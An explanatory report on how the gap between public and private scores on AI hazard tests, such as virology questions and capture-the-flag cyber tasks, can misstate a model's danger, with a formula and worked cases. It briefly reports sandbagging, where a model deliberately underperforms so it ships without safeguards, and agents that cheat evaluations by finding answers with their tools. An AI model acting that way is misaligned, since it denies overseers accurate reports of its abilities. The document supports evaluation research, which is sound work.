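# Using public and private test scores to tell whether AI hazard tests overstate or understate danger

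## Hazard tests, public and private questions, and the two directions of error

A hazard test measures whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as troubleshooting virology work or exploiting software flaws. AI companies, government institutes and outside research groups run these tests before a model is released. Some test owners publish part of their question set and withhold the rest, mainly because a model trained on a question and its answer may repeat the answer without having the skill. A model tested on both parts gets a public score and a private score. The gap is the public score minus the private score, and people often interpret it as the size and direction of the error that publication causes.

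### What the tests ask and what the scores decide

The Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, uses difficult multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 different selections and ten allow 1,024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's Astra model, 36 virology experts averaged 22.1% on these questions. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as its warning line. Other biology tests use simpler material. For example, the ProtocolQA questions in the LAB-Bench test require the model to find an error deliberately added to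 a published laboratory protocol, according to Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025).

The usual cyber task is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester sets up a target, such as a web server with a faulty login page, and hides a string of text (the flag) where only someone who has broken in can read it. The model gets a command line and other tools, which it uses to probe the target, write code, read the output and try again. When it submits a string, a program checks it against the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attack. The format comes from human contests, which AI models now enter. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in one of that year's hardest events, where it came 25th and beat 93% of the human field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a longer version, in which a series of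 flags across a simulated computer network marks the steps of a single attack.

Companies compare the scores with thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level. After OpenAI adjusted the scores for refusals, Astra passed the warning line on three of four tests of laboratory skill. As a precaution, the company treats the model as High in biology and chemistry. The cybersecurity results had larger consequences. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after internal tests and expert assessments it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the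 company had concluded by September 1, based on public tests, private tests and trial attacks by experts, that Astra met the Critical level. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work.

Anthropic reasoned similarly about biology in 2025. It turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Under this kind of rule, a high score can lead to stronger protections without proving danger, as long as it prevents the company from ruling danger out.

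### Who can see the questions

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish a test's content (the questions, answer keys and scoring rules) from its design (what the test should measure and the evidence that it does so). They favour keeping the content private and making the design public, because outsiders have to take the owner's word about a wholly secret test, and the owner may have clients among the companies it tests. Below, "public" and "private" refer to content. The public split is the questions that anyone can obtain, and the private split is the questions that the owner withholds.

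Many private test questions are still sent to the companies whose models are being tested. ARC Prize, a foundation whose ARC-AGI puzzles test abstract reasoning rather than hazards, divides its withheld puzzles into a private group, which only a few trusted parties can access, and a semi-private group, which it sends to an AI company's servers whenever it tests that company's model. The companies agree to retain no data, but the foundation accepts that some leakage may occur over time. Any outsider who tests a commercial model faces the same problem because, as Truong and colleagues point out, every call to the model must include the full question. A developer that tests its own model doesn't have to send the questions to another company, but it then holds them itself.

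Exposure means any route by which published test material reaches a model. The familiar route is training on web text that includes the questions or their solutions. A model can also find the material during the test, which requires no memory of the question. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, lists searching for benchmark answers online among the ways a model can score highly without solving the task. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found that AI agents can use their tools to cheat, and it built software to search its old test transcripts for cases.

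### Effort and the number of attempts

A score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, attempts and extra training they use to bring out what a model can do. NAAIMES warns that poor elicitation can misestimate ability, either because the default settings hide it or because the elicitation overfits, meaning that testers tune their prompts too closely to particular questions for the gain to carry over to others. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold (the software that supplies tools and instructions) around one leading model. This raised the model's score on the institute's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself.

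Then there is the matter of how many tries count. Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Choosing pass@1 or pass@10 can change how large the gap between two models appears. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the UK institute tested two models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Their pass@1 scores are therefore about 60% and 30%, but the formula gives pass@10 scores of more than 99% and 97%. Published results mix the two ways of counting. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security firm's account of its tests, Astra has an average success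 rate of 59% on one set of challenges, while on another set it "solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once". Pass@10 is closer to the danger from an attacker who can fail nine times without consequence, while pass@1 is closer for an attacker whom defenders would catch after the first failure.

### Three ways to arrange public and private questions

A split, in the strict sense, divides a single pool of questions at random. For example, the owner of a test might have 400 questions, all written by the same people following the same instructions, and randomly choose 300 to publish. Any difference in difficulty between the published and private questions is then due to chance, and is likely to be smaller when the pool is larger.

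More often, someone writes the private set separately, later or for another purpose. People still call the pair a public and private split, although no one divided the questions between the sets at random. For example, ExploitBench is a public test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had met old flaws of this kind in training, so it built an internal version from 20 high-severity flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. If a model did worse on the newer set, it might have remembered the older flaws, the newer flaws might be harder to exploit, or both.

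Other tests are entirely private. OpenAI and the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, and OpenAI has never published any of them. The UK AI Security Institute keeps two private sets of open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. Scores on these tests can be useful, but there are no public scores to compare them with, so the gap between public and private performance cannot be calculated.

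### What it costs to be wrong

To call a score too high or too low, one needs something to compare it with. The natural reference is the score a model would get if it had never met the questions, did its best and had suitable tools: its unexposed full-effort score. Nobody observes this number directly. A reported score above it overstates the hazard, and a reported score below it understates the hazard. (Whether a high mark on paper means that a novice could build a weapon is a further question. Ho and Berg point out that the tests largely miss hands-on skill and access to a laboratory.)

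When a test overstates a model's danger, the company builds unnecessary protections that burden users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that the checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. That friction may be justified if the model is as capable as the tests suggest, but if exposure to the test questions inflated the scores, defenders lose time and gain little.

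An overstated score can also make a rival look more capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-source models trail the best proprietary ones by four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of mainstream benchmarks, and by eight months on tests from the research group METR that measure the length of tasks a model can complete. The institute suggests that developers behind the frontier may optimise more heavily for the mainstream benchmarks, though open models may also just be worse at long tasks. If the first explanation is right, the index makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

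Understating danger can lead to the release of a dangerous model. The institute worries about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test and its developer then releases it without proper safeguards. Refusing to answer affects a score in much the same way. Astra scored 63.33% on the 60 Gryphon questions, well under the 80% that OpenAI uses as its warning line. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%, above that line. The 90% is an upper bound, since Astra would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. Developers also have a motive to leave such errors uncorrected. Ho and Berg note that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous biological abilities, or to test for them too little, because a bad result brings extra safety work.

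Understating danger is the worse error, because a company can relax a needless safeguard but cannot take back help that an attacker has already received. Ho and Berg regard a poor score on a biology test as a good sign that the model adds little risk, and a strong score as highly ambiguous. If so, companies must rely mainly on low scores to rule out a danger, and a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could.

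### The common inference

When a model scores higher on the public questions than on the private ones, readers usually conclude that it must have seen the public questions, and that the public score overstates its ability by about the size of the gap. If the model scores 80% on the public split and 65% on the private one, they deduct 15 points and treat 65% as the accurate figure. By the same reasoning, they would take a private score above the public one as a sign that the public test understates the danger.

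The calculation is appealing because it needs only two scores and a subtraction, with no access to the model's training data, and gives an answer in percentage points that can be used directly as a correction. The mechanism behind it, in which leaked questions inflate scores, is also real. Truong and colleagues cite GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Official bodies use similar reasoning when they design tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* covers a US government programme, begun in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot access, to prevent this inflation. The organisers of a 2026 session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, went further and wrote that contamination becomes "impossible by design" when tests are never released.

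A gap between public and private scores can also arise because the public questions are easier. In 2024 ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared public and semi-private scores for five entries. The program that won the 2020 ARC competition scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the semi-private ones, Claude 3.5 scored 21% and 14%, GPT-4o 9% and 5%, and Gemini 1.5 8% and 4.5%. The fifth entry scored 42% and 43%. The drops in the other four could mean that they had learned the public puzzles. But ARC Prize now describes the public puzzles of that first version as easier than the semi-private ones, which would produce a gap even for a model that had seen neither.

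## What a public–private gap measures and which errors it misses

Easier public questions can mislead the common inference, and so can errors that move both scores by the same amount, because they leave no gap. To separate these effects, the formula below writes each score as a sum of the things that affect it. The formula was devised for this report and is not an established statistical model, although several published formulas resemble parts of it.

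### Building the formula

Let T be the unexposed full-effort score on the public split.

Exposure can push the reported score up or down from there. The memorisation effect, m, is the number of percentage points that the model gains on public questions because of exposure. The suppression effect, s, is the number of points it loses on public questions because they are known, for example because its developer trained it to refuse them. The shared error, c, usually has nothing to do with publication and moves public and private scores equally. It is negative when it lowers them, as happens when testers give the model poor tools or a filter blocks every question about viruses. It is positive when it raises them, as a scoring program that accepts wrong answers would. So

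public score = T + m − s + c.

The private questions may be harder or easier than the public ones. The difficulty difference, d, is how much easier the public split is than the private one for a model that has seen neither, so an unexposed model at full effort would score T − d on the private split. Leakage, l, is the number of points the model gains on private questions because they have become known, perhaps through the logs of an earlier test. The same letter has to cover carry-over, in which practice on the public questions helps with private questions that never got out, since the arithmetic is identical. The shared error appears again:

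private score = T − d + l + c.

Subtracting the private score from the public score removes T and c:

gap = d + m − s − l.

The error of the public score is the public score minus T:

error = m − s + c.

The gap carries some information about the public score's error because m and s appear in both lines. But d and l affect only the gap, and c affects only the error. A tester has two scores and six unknowns. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how AI evaluations fail, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue more generally that test scores alone cannot determine how far a measure has drifted from its target. Determining the drift requires a separate measurement of the target.

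Adding the effects together is a simplification, because a model with a T of 95 can gain at most 5 points from memorisation, and a shared fault may remove a fraction of the model's successes rather than a fixed number of points. Suppose T is 60 and memorisation would lift the public score to 68, but a faulty tool spoils a third of all successful attempts. The public score falls to about 45 and the private score to 40. The gap is still positive, though it has shrunk from 8 points to about 5, but the public score is now about 15 points below T.

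### Similar formulas in the literature

The closest published analysis comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. They divided the difference between a model's error rates on the old and new sets into three parts: an adaptivity gap, from researchers' years of tuning models on the old set; a distribution gap, from any systematic difference in difficulty between the old and new images; and a generalization gap, from random sampling error. The adaptivity gap corresponds roughly to m and the distribution gap to d. They have no terms for suppression or shared error, presumably because an image classifier cannot refuse a photograph and needs little elicitation.

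*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses a shorter version for language models, comparing published questions with private rewrites that keep the same numbers, facts and answer. The observed gap is the part due to exposure plus the gap the same model would have shown without exposure. Testers can estimate the total but never observe the second part directly.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a single score as the sum of the model's true quality, a systematic bias, and random noise that grows as the test becomes less valid. If two splits have the same systematic bias, subtracting one score from the other removes it, just as it removes c.

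Opoku and Banahene's experiment accidentally showed that a large error can leave the public–private gap almost unchanged when it affects both scores. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on school maths problems and limited each answer to 320 tokens (word fragments). The limit cut off about 30% of the answers, and the scoring program did not recognise a format that the model often used for its final result. The model scored 71.0% on the published wording and 71.5% on the rewrites. With a longer limit and a better scoring program, it scored 93.0% and 93.8%. The original set-up had understated the model's ability by about 22 points, but fixing it moved the gap only from −0.5 to −0.8.

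### Four worked cases

The table applies the formula to invented numbers. T is 60 in every row, and any effect not listed in a row is zero.

| What affects the scores | Public score | Private score | Gap | Error of the public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation (m = 8) and weak elicitation (c = −20) | 48 | 40 | +8 | −12 |
| Easier public questions (d = 5) | 60 | 55 | +5 | 0 |
| Memorisation (m = 10) and equal leakage (l = 10) | 70 | 70 | 0 | +10 |
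| Memorisation and suppression of equal size (m = 6, s = 6), with weak elicitation (c = −15) | 45 | 45 | 0 | −15 |

A full-effort test would have given a score of 60, so the public score of 48 is 12 points too low and the private score of 40 is 20 points too low. Weak elicitation lowered both scores, but memorisation raised the public one by 8 points, which leaves the contaminated score closer to the correct value. A reader who saw only the 48 and the 40 would normally conclude that the public score overstates the hazard by 8 points, and would take 40 as the better figure. If the company's warning line were 50, the model would fall below it on both splits, although it would have been above the line in a full-effort test.

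When a gap exists only because the public questions are easier, deducting it turns an accurate score into one that understates the hazard. ImageNet seems to be a large real example. Recht and colleagues collected new images by following the original instructions, and models lost 11 to 14 points on them. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Instead they lost slightly less. The model that scored best on the old images lost 10.7 points, while AlexNet, a much older model, lost 12.5. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

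Scores on the public and private splits can rise equally even when the private questions have stayed secret. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) randomly divided the 250 reasoning problems in the MuSR test into two halves. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on copies of one half, with worked solutions, and then tested it on both. The model scored 66.0% before training. Afterwards it scored 87.9% on the half used for training and 87.3% on the other half. The gap was only 0.6 points, although the score on the training half had risen by nearly 22.

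A model that improves on unseen questions may have learned something, in which case the higher score isn't an error. Spiesberger and colleagues checked this with a related test of detective puzzles, on which the model did no better after training. That suggests it had learned the pattern of MuSR problems and not a broader ability to reason. The check is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles both before and after training.

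The last row of the table is probably the worst for safety, because both scores are 15 points too low, but they match, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. Memorisation raised the public score and suppression lowered it by the same amount. Weak elicitation lowered both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the gap.

### When the signs agree

Rearranging the formula shows what stands between the gap and the error:

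error = gap − d + l + c.

If d, l and c are all zero, the gap equals the error. Otherwise, the two still have the same sign unless the three terms together are large enough to make the result zero or reverse its sign. Which terms can do this depends on the sign of the gap.

People usually interpret a positive gap as a sign that the test overstates danger. This is correct only if the gap is larger than d − l − c. It is wrong if the public questions are sufficiently easier than the private ones, or if a shared error lowers both scores enough. Leakage cannot make it wrong, because leakage shrinks the gap. If some private questions have leaked and the gap is still positive, the overstatement is larger than it looks.

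People would interpret a negative gap as understated danger, which is correct only if l + c − d is smaller than the size of the gap. The errors that can make this interpretation wrong differ from those for a positive gap. Leakage, easier private questions, or a shared error that raises both scores can now reverse the sign, while weak elicitation only makes the understatement worse. When the gap is zero, the error equals l + c − d, which can be positive, negative or zero.

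When the gap is of ordinary size, a small error can change whether the public score overstates or understates the hazard. Suppose the public score is 6 points higher than the private score, and 2 of those points come from easier public questions. The public score then overstates the hazard only if faults shared by both tests have lowered it by less than 4 points. If a missing tool or an occasional refusal has lowered it by 5, the public score is 1 point too low.

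### How plausible the conditions are

Equal difficulty is the condition researchers question most often. In *ConStat*, a method for detecting contamination, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) write that comparing two tests directly requires both to have the same spread of difficulty, a strong assumption that is "rarely true". Difficulty can differ greatly even when the questions have the same meaning. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) studied HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending to a passage. Uncontaminated models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, because paraphrasing had made the deliberately tricky endings harder.

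The direction of the gap isn't safe to guess either. Codeforces problems come with public and private test cases, which are inputs that a submitted program must handle. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found that on problems released after the model's training cutoff, pass rates were higher on the private cases, even though programmers generally regard the public ones as simple examples. The paper suggests that the private cases were easier. Their median input was 27 characters, compared with 38 for the public ones.

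Test owners can make the public and private splits more comparable by matching them carefully. In *GIM* (2026), a broad reasoning test, ability estimates from the public and private questions correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations. Owners can measure any remaining difference between the splits by testing models that cannot have seen either one.

Keeping the private questions secret does not ensure that private scores gain nothing from exposure. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five kinds of contamination and argue that withholding the questions stops only one, direct exposure to the questions. A model may also have read the published material the questions were based on. It may have learned of a later event that answers a question about the future, or be so familiar with the general pattern that it can skip the intended reasoning.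 It may also find the answers during the test. These other four kinds can raise private scores as well as public ones. Contamination from source material is common in expert fields, including cybersecurity, where question writers usually need a public record to establish the right answer.

Experiments that plant a known leak give an idea of how large carry-over is. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often reworded versions of test problems occur naturally in training data, then trained three models on data containing them at that rate. Compared with models trained on clean data, these gained 13 to 17 points on the half of the problems whose reworded versions they had seen and 10 to 11 points on the other half. In this experiment, the gap between the two halves therefore had the right sign but was only 3 to 6 points, a quarter to a third of the actual inflation.

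The gap can also have the wrong sign. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on published maths questions. On average the models gained 25 points on those questions and 19 on private rewrites they had never seen, leaving a visible gap of 6. One model, StableLM, gained 18.0 points on the published wording and 21.3 on the rewrites. Its gap of −3.3 would usually be taken to mean that the public score was too low, when it was 18 points too high. Carry-over was probably strong here because a private rewrite is closer to its public original than a different private question would be. The models were also small, and the leak was heavier than most accidental ones would be.

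Leaking the private version causes the same reversal more directly. Xiao and Cheng examined models that other researchers had trained on the paraphrases instead of the originals. After correcting for difficulty, they found that these models did 9.1 points worse on the originals than on the paraphrases. But the models did 33.4 points better on the paraphrases than on newly generated questions. If both figures have the same baseline, the models also did about 24 points better on the originals than on the new questions, so their score on the originals was heavily inflated even though the gap was negative.

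For hazard tests, the condition least likely to hold is that shared error is small. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block them, and both safeguards respond to a question's topic whether or not the question is public. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), companies' filters blocked so many biosecurity requests that only a fraction of the test runs reached the evaluation stage. Poor tools have a similar effect. Reflection tested its Beam model on hacking challenges using software it had not tuned for cybersecurity, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that better software would probably have raised the scores.

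The UK AI Security Institute gained nearly 10 points by improving its scaffold, and counting Astra's refusals as correct added up to 27 points on OpenAI's bioweapons questions. By comparison, exposure produced gaps of only 3 to 6 points in the planted-leak experiments. Outsiders also have trouble checking how much effort went into elicitation, since only 13% of the documents that Angulo and colleagues examined stated it. So without separate evidence about refusals and elicitation, a small positive gap on a hazard test is poor evidence that the public score overstates what the model can do.

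### The most favourable case

The common inference from the gap is right about both the sign and the size of the error when the owner divided one pool of questions at random, the testers brought out the model's full ability, and exposure did not raise scores on the private questions. In that case d, l and c are zero apart from chance, and the gap and the error both equal m − s.

Recht and colleagues would have preferred a design of this kind, in which the makers of an image collection gather a larger set, split it at random and keep one part hidden for several years. They knew of no such hidden part for either of their collections. Dekoninck and colleagues used a similar split in their experiments for *ConStat*. They trained models on half of each test and took the gap between scores on the two halves as the true effect of contamination on the questions used in training.

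In one experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, the public–private gap nearly matched the gain from training on test problems. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of a random half of MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. The model's score rose from 46.4% before training to 63.0% on the problems it had studied and 48.8% on the others. The gap was 14.2 points and the gain was 16.6, so a reader who subtracted the gap from the studied-problem score would have been only 2.4 points off. On MuSR, the same random splitting had given a gap of almost zero. Random splitting makes the two halves similar in difficulty, but it doesn't prevent carry-over, where training on one half raises scores on the other. A tester who sees only the final scores cannot tell which of the two patterns applies.

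Even with a perfect split, the gap measures only the net effect of memorisation and suppression. A gap of 6 points may come from 6 points of memorisation and no suppression, or from 16 points of memorisation and 10 of suppression. The public score is 6 points too high in both cases, but in the second, someone might restore the 10 suppressed points by undoing the model's refusal training. When there is carry-over or leakage, the gap, after correction for difficulty, can at most estimate m − s − l, which is the effect of exposure on public questions (m − s) minus its effect on private ones (l).

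### From the score to the danger

Three kinds of error are easy to confuse. The exposure error, m − s, is the effect of publication on the public score. The total score error, m − s + c, also includes the faults that affect both splits. In the table's first row, the exposure error is +8 and the total score error is −12, so publication inflated the score, but the score is still too low. The third kind of error is the mismatch between the test and real danger. Even if T is exactly right as a score, it may be a poor guide to the harm that the model could help cause.

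In *FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define such a capability as a potential for harm. Actual harm also depends on the user's intentions, the setting and any filters on the model's output. They separately score what the model knows, how well it resists attempts to get round its refusals, and how usable its answers are when it complies. In their view, a test of knowledge alone overstates risk because a model may know dangerous facts and refuse to share them. The knowledge score is more relevant for someone who has removed the refusals from an open model. The framework leaves out long autonomous operations and work in the physical world, so a model with a low score could still be dangerous.

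Hacking challenges have a related limit. The ones Reflection used for Beam are isolated from the internet, have a planted flag as a clear goal, and have no defenders. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats strong performance as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model would help with real attacks.

Two experiments with people show how wide this mismatch can be in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Novices with models scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the others scored 5.1%. Across all tests, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, although it made no clear difference on one test of long-form virology.

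*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models still seem to have helped somewhat. People who had them got further on 21 of 22 monitored steps, and in a later analysis that pooled the tasks, their estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the others. The uncertainty range for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, is compatible with a substantial benefit or with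 none.

The public and private splits of a written virology test leave out the same hands-on work, so any mismatch this causes between scores and real danger cancels out of the gap, just as c does. Detecting it requires an outside measurement such as this trial. The trial tested only mid-2025 models, with novices who often struggled to get accurate answers from them, so its results may understate what later models can do for a more practised user.

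## Checking that the public and private questions are equally hard

Testers need an estimate of d, the difficulty difference, before they can attribute a gap to exposure. They have five main ways to get one. Roughly from strongest to weakest, they can assign questions to the two splits at random, measure the gap on models that existed before the questions came out, have experts grade the questions without knowing which split they belong to, compare people's scores on the two splits, or work out each question's difficulty from the answers of many models. The last method ranks lowest because models that have seen the questions can distort its estimates. It is much stronger when none of the models has seen them.

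### Random assignment

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, proposes a standard for comparison sets. Someone who sees only the text of a question should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. Randomly splitting one pool of questions meets this standard exactly, and writing a second set later to match the first meets it approximately. Two common arrangements fail the standard, which are using a second set that is newer and so differs in topics and vocabulary, and using one from a different source. OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench is an example of the first.

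Randomly assigning questions to the public and private sets doesn't require a theory of what makes a question hard. On average, it balances obscure facts, long instructions, misleading images and topics that models refuse to discuss, even for models that don't exist yet. A single draw can still be uneven, but the test's owner can reduce that risk by pairing similar questions and tossing a coin within each pair. Questions based on the same document should go in the same set, to limit how much knowing the public questions helps with the private ones.

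Owners can check whether an existing pair of splits meets the standard without showing anyone the private questions. They train a simple text classifier to tell public questions from private ones. Braun suggests doing this before any other comparison. Accuracy near 50% means the matching worked, while accuracy well above that means every score difference between the sets needs a caveat. The classifier uses only the wording of the questions, so it can miss a difference in difficulty, and it can also flag two sets that differ in style but are equally hard.

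### Placebo gaps

A model finished before publication cannot have trained on the published questions, so the memorisation and suppression effects are normally zero for it. If the private questions have also stayed private, the remaining gap between its public and private scores, called the placebo gap, comes from the difference in difficulty plus chance. Testers subtract the placebo gap from a later model's gap, and exposure might explain the remainder.

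MCP-Atlas, a test of general tool use from the data company Scale AI, shows how much the subtraction can matter. Each of its 1,000 tasks requires a model to pick the right software tools from a list that includes plausible wrong ones and combine their results. In one task, the model has to find a research paper's abstract and look up a company's most successful advertising campaigns in the company's database. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) randomly divided the tasks into 500 public and 500 private ones and tested 20 models on both halves.

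Nineteen of the 20 models did better on the public half. The gaps ran from −0.8 to +9.6 points and clustered by provider, averaging 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for the three open models. Meta's only model, Muse Spark, had a gap of 0.4. Bandi and colleagues treat the pattern as "an audit signal rather than evidence of contamination" because they have few models and uneven groups. They don't draw the common inference that OpenAI's models had memorised many of the public tasks.

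The dates of the models support that caution. An earlier version of *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2025), dated December 18, 2025, announced the release of the public half. At least four of the 20 models are older than that, going by the dates in their identifiers. Scale AI's leaderboard gives each model's pass rate on all 1,000 tasks and on the public 500. Because the halves are equal in size, the private rate can be calculated from those two rates.

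| Model | Date in identifier | Public pass rate | Private pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 62.0% | 57.0% | +5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 1, 2025 | 41.2% | 39.2% | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 53.6% | 46.6% | +7.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 71.8% | 63.4% | +8.4 |

These four gaps average 5.6 points, the same as the average for the other 16 models. If training on the public tasks had raised the later models' scores, their gaps should be larger. Some of the 16 may also predate the release, which would weaken the comparison, but the table still shows that a model can have a gap of 8.4 points without having trained on the published tasks. Bandi and colleagues use any gap above 6 points as a trigger for an audit. Ten of the 20 models exceed that threshold, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

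The gaps also cluster by provider among the older models, averaging 7.7 points for OpenAI's two and 3.5 for Anthropic's two. The public half therefore seems to be easier for some model families than for others, perhaps because the testers connected each company's models to the tools through that company's own interface. This makes older models from the same family a better placebo than an average across all providers. GPT-5.4 has the largest gap, at 9.6 points. Subtracting the 7.7-point average for OpenAI's older models leaves 1.9, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 500 tasks in each half. Deducting the full 9.6 points would mostly correct for the public tasks being easier.

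It is less clear why a random split came out this uneven. Chance would produce an average gap of 5.6 points in at most about 6% of random splits of this size. The draw may not have been purely random either, since Scale AI describes the public half as "designed to be representative" of the whole. Some models may also have looked up the answers. The published scores reflect the state of the servers in May 2026, months after the release, and some tasks supply web search. A model's age rules out exposure only in training, so even a model from 2025 could in principle have found a published task online, along with the solution Scale AI released with it. There's no evidence that this happened, but a placebo test is cleaner if the testers run it before publishing the tasks or cut off web access.

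A different problem is that tests run before the tasks were released could have leaked them. According to Scale AI's *open sourcing mcp atlas*, the company introduced the test in September and released the tasks later, so AI companies' servers had already received tasks from both halves before the release. Any leak from those runs would probably have helped models on both halves about equally, without changing the gap between public and private scores.

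The placebo gap is also an estimate, so subtracting it adds its uncertainty to the result. Braun had this problem with a method that looks for traces of memorised text inside a model. The method compares suspect questions with clean ones, then subtracts the difference between two groups of clean questions. That correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance variation in the test itself. One result had looked significant, but its p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun included the correction's uncertainty.

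### Graders and human test-takers

If no clean model is available, the owner can ask experts to estimate how hard the questions are, for example by how many hours a skilled person would need for each. The owner first shuffles the two splits together and removes any sign of where each question came from. This blinding matters because experts may rate a task as harder if they know it comes from the private split, which is supposed to be the serious one. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of public and private cyber tasks did not use blinded grading. Blinding can fail in a small field, since specialists may recognise a published challenge.

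Experts judge how hard a question is for people, but models struggle with different things. One problem in *GIM*, Meta's reasoning test, asks for a paragraph about a laboratory difficulty, addressed to a friend who got the same offer of a chemistry PhD and then became a coal miner. Four leading models averaged 10% on it because they explained basics that the friend would already know. The same models averaged 52% on a problem about a chase through two ten-storey buildings, which takes eight steps of reasoning about speeds and staircases. Most graders would presumably have rated the first problem easier. This mismatch does no harm if it affects the public and private questions equally, but graders can't tell whether it does.

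Instead of relying on graders' guesses about difficulty, the owner can give people of similar training a mixture of public and private questions and compare their success rates. A hard virology question or hacking task may take an expert hours, so each question gets only a few attempts and the success rates are noisy. Participants may also have seen the public questions. If they can use AI models, as the 246 participants in *GIM*'s human comparison could, those models may have been trained on the public questions too. This didn't affect GIM's comparison because every problem was still private, but it would make the same comparison unreliable after publication.

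The clearest example of matching on human scores is GSM1k, a set of 1,000 school arithmetic problems written to mirror the public test GSM8K, with similar human success rates, numbers of steps and sizes of answer. According to Braun, some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones lost little or nothing. The drop may come from memorised problems, heavy tuning to GSM8K's style, or a difference in difficulty that the matching missed. The leading models' results are only weak evidence against a difference in difficulty, because a model that solves nearly everything in both sets will show a small gap whatever the cause.

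Matching can also create a difference in difficulty, as it did in the ImageNet replication. Recht and colleagues asked online workers whether each image showed the object named on its label, and picked new images so that the share of workers who said yes was similar in both sets. Models still did worse on the new images. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to the matching step. Only a handful of workers judged each image, so the shares were noisy, and the candidate images were less clear on average than the originals. Some unclear images got into the new set because the few workers who saw them happened to say yes. After correcting for this, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

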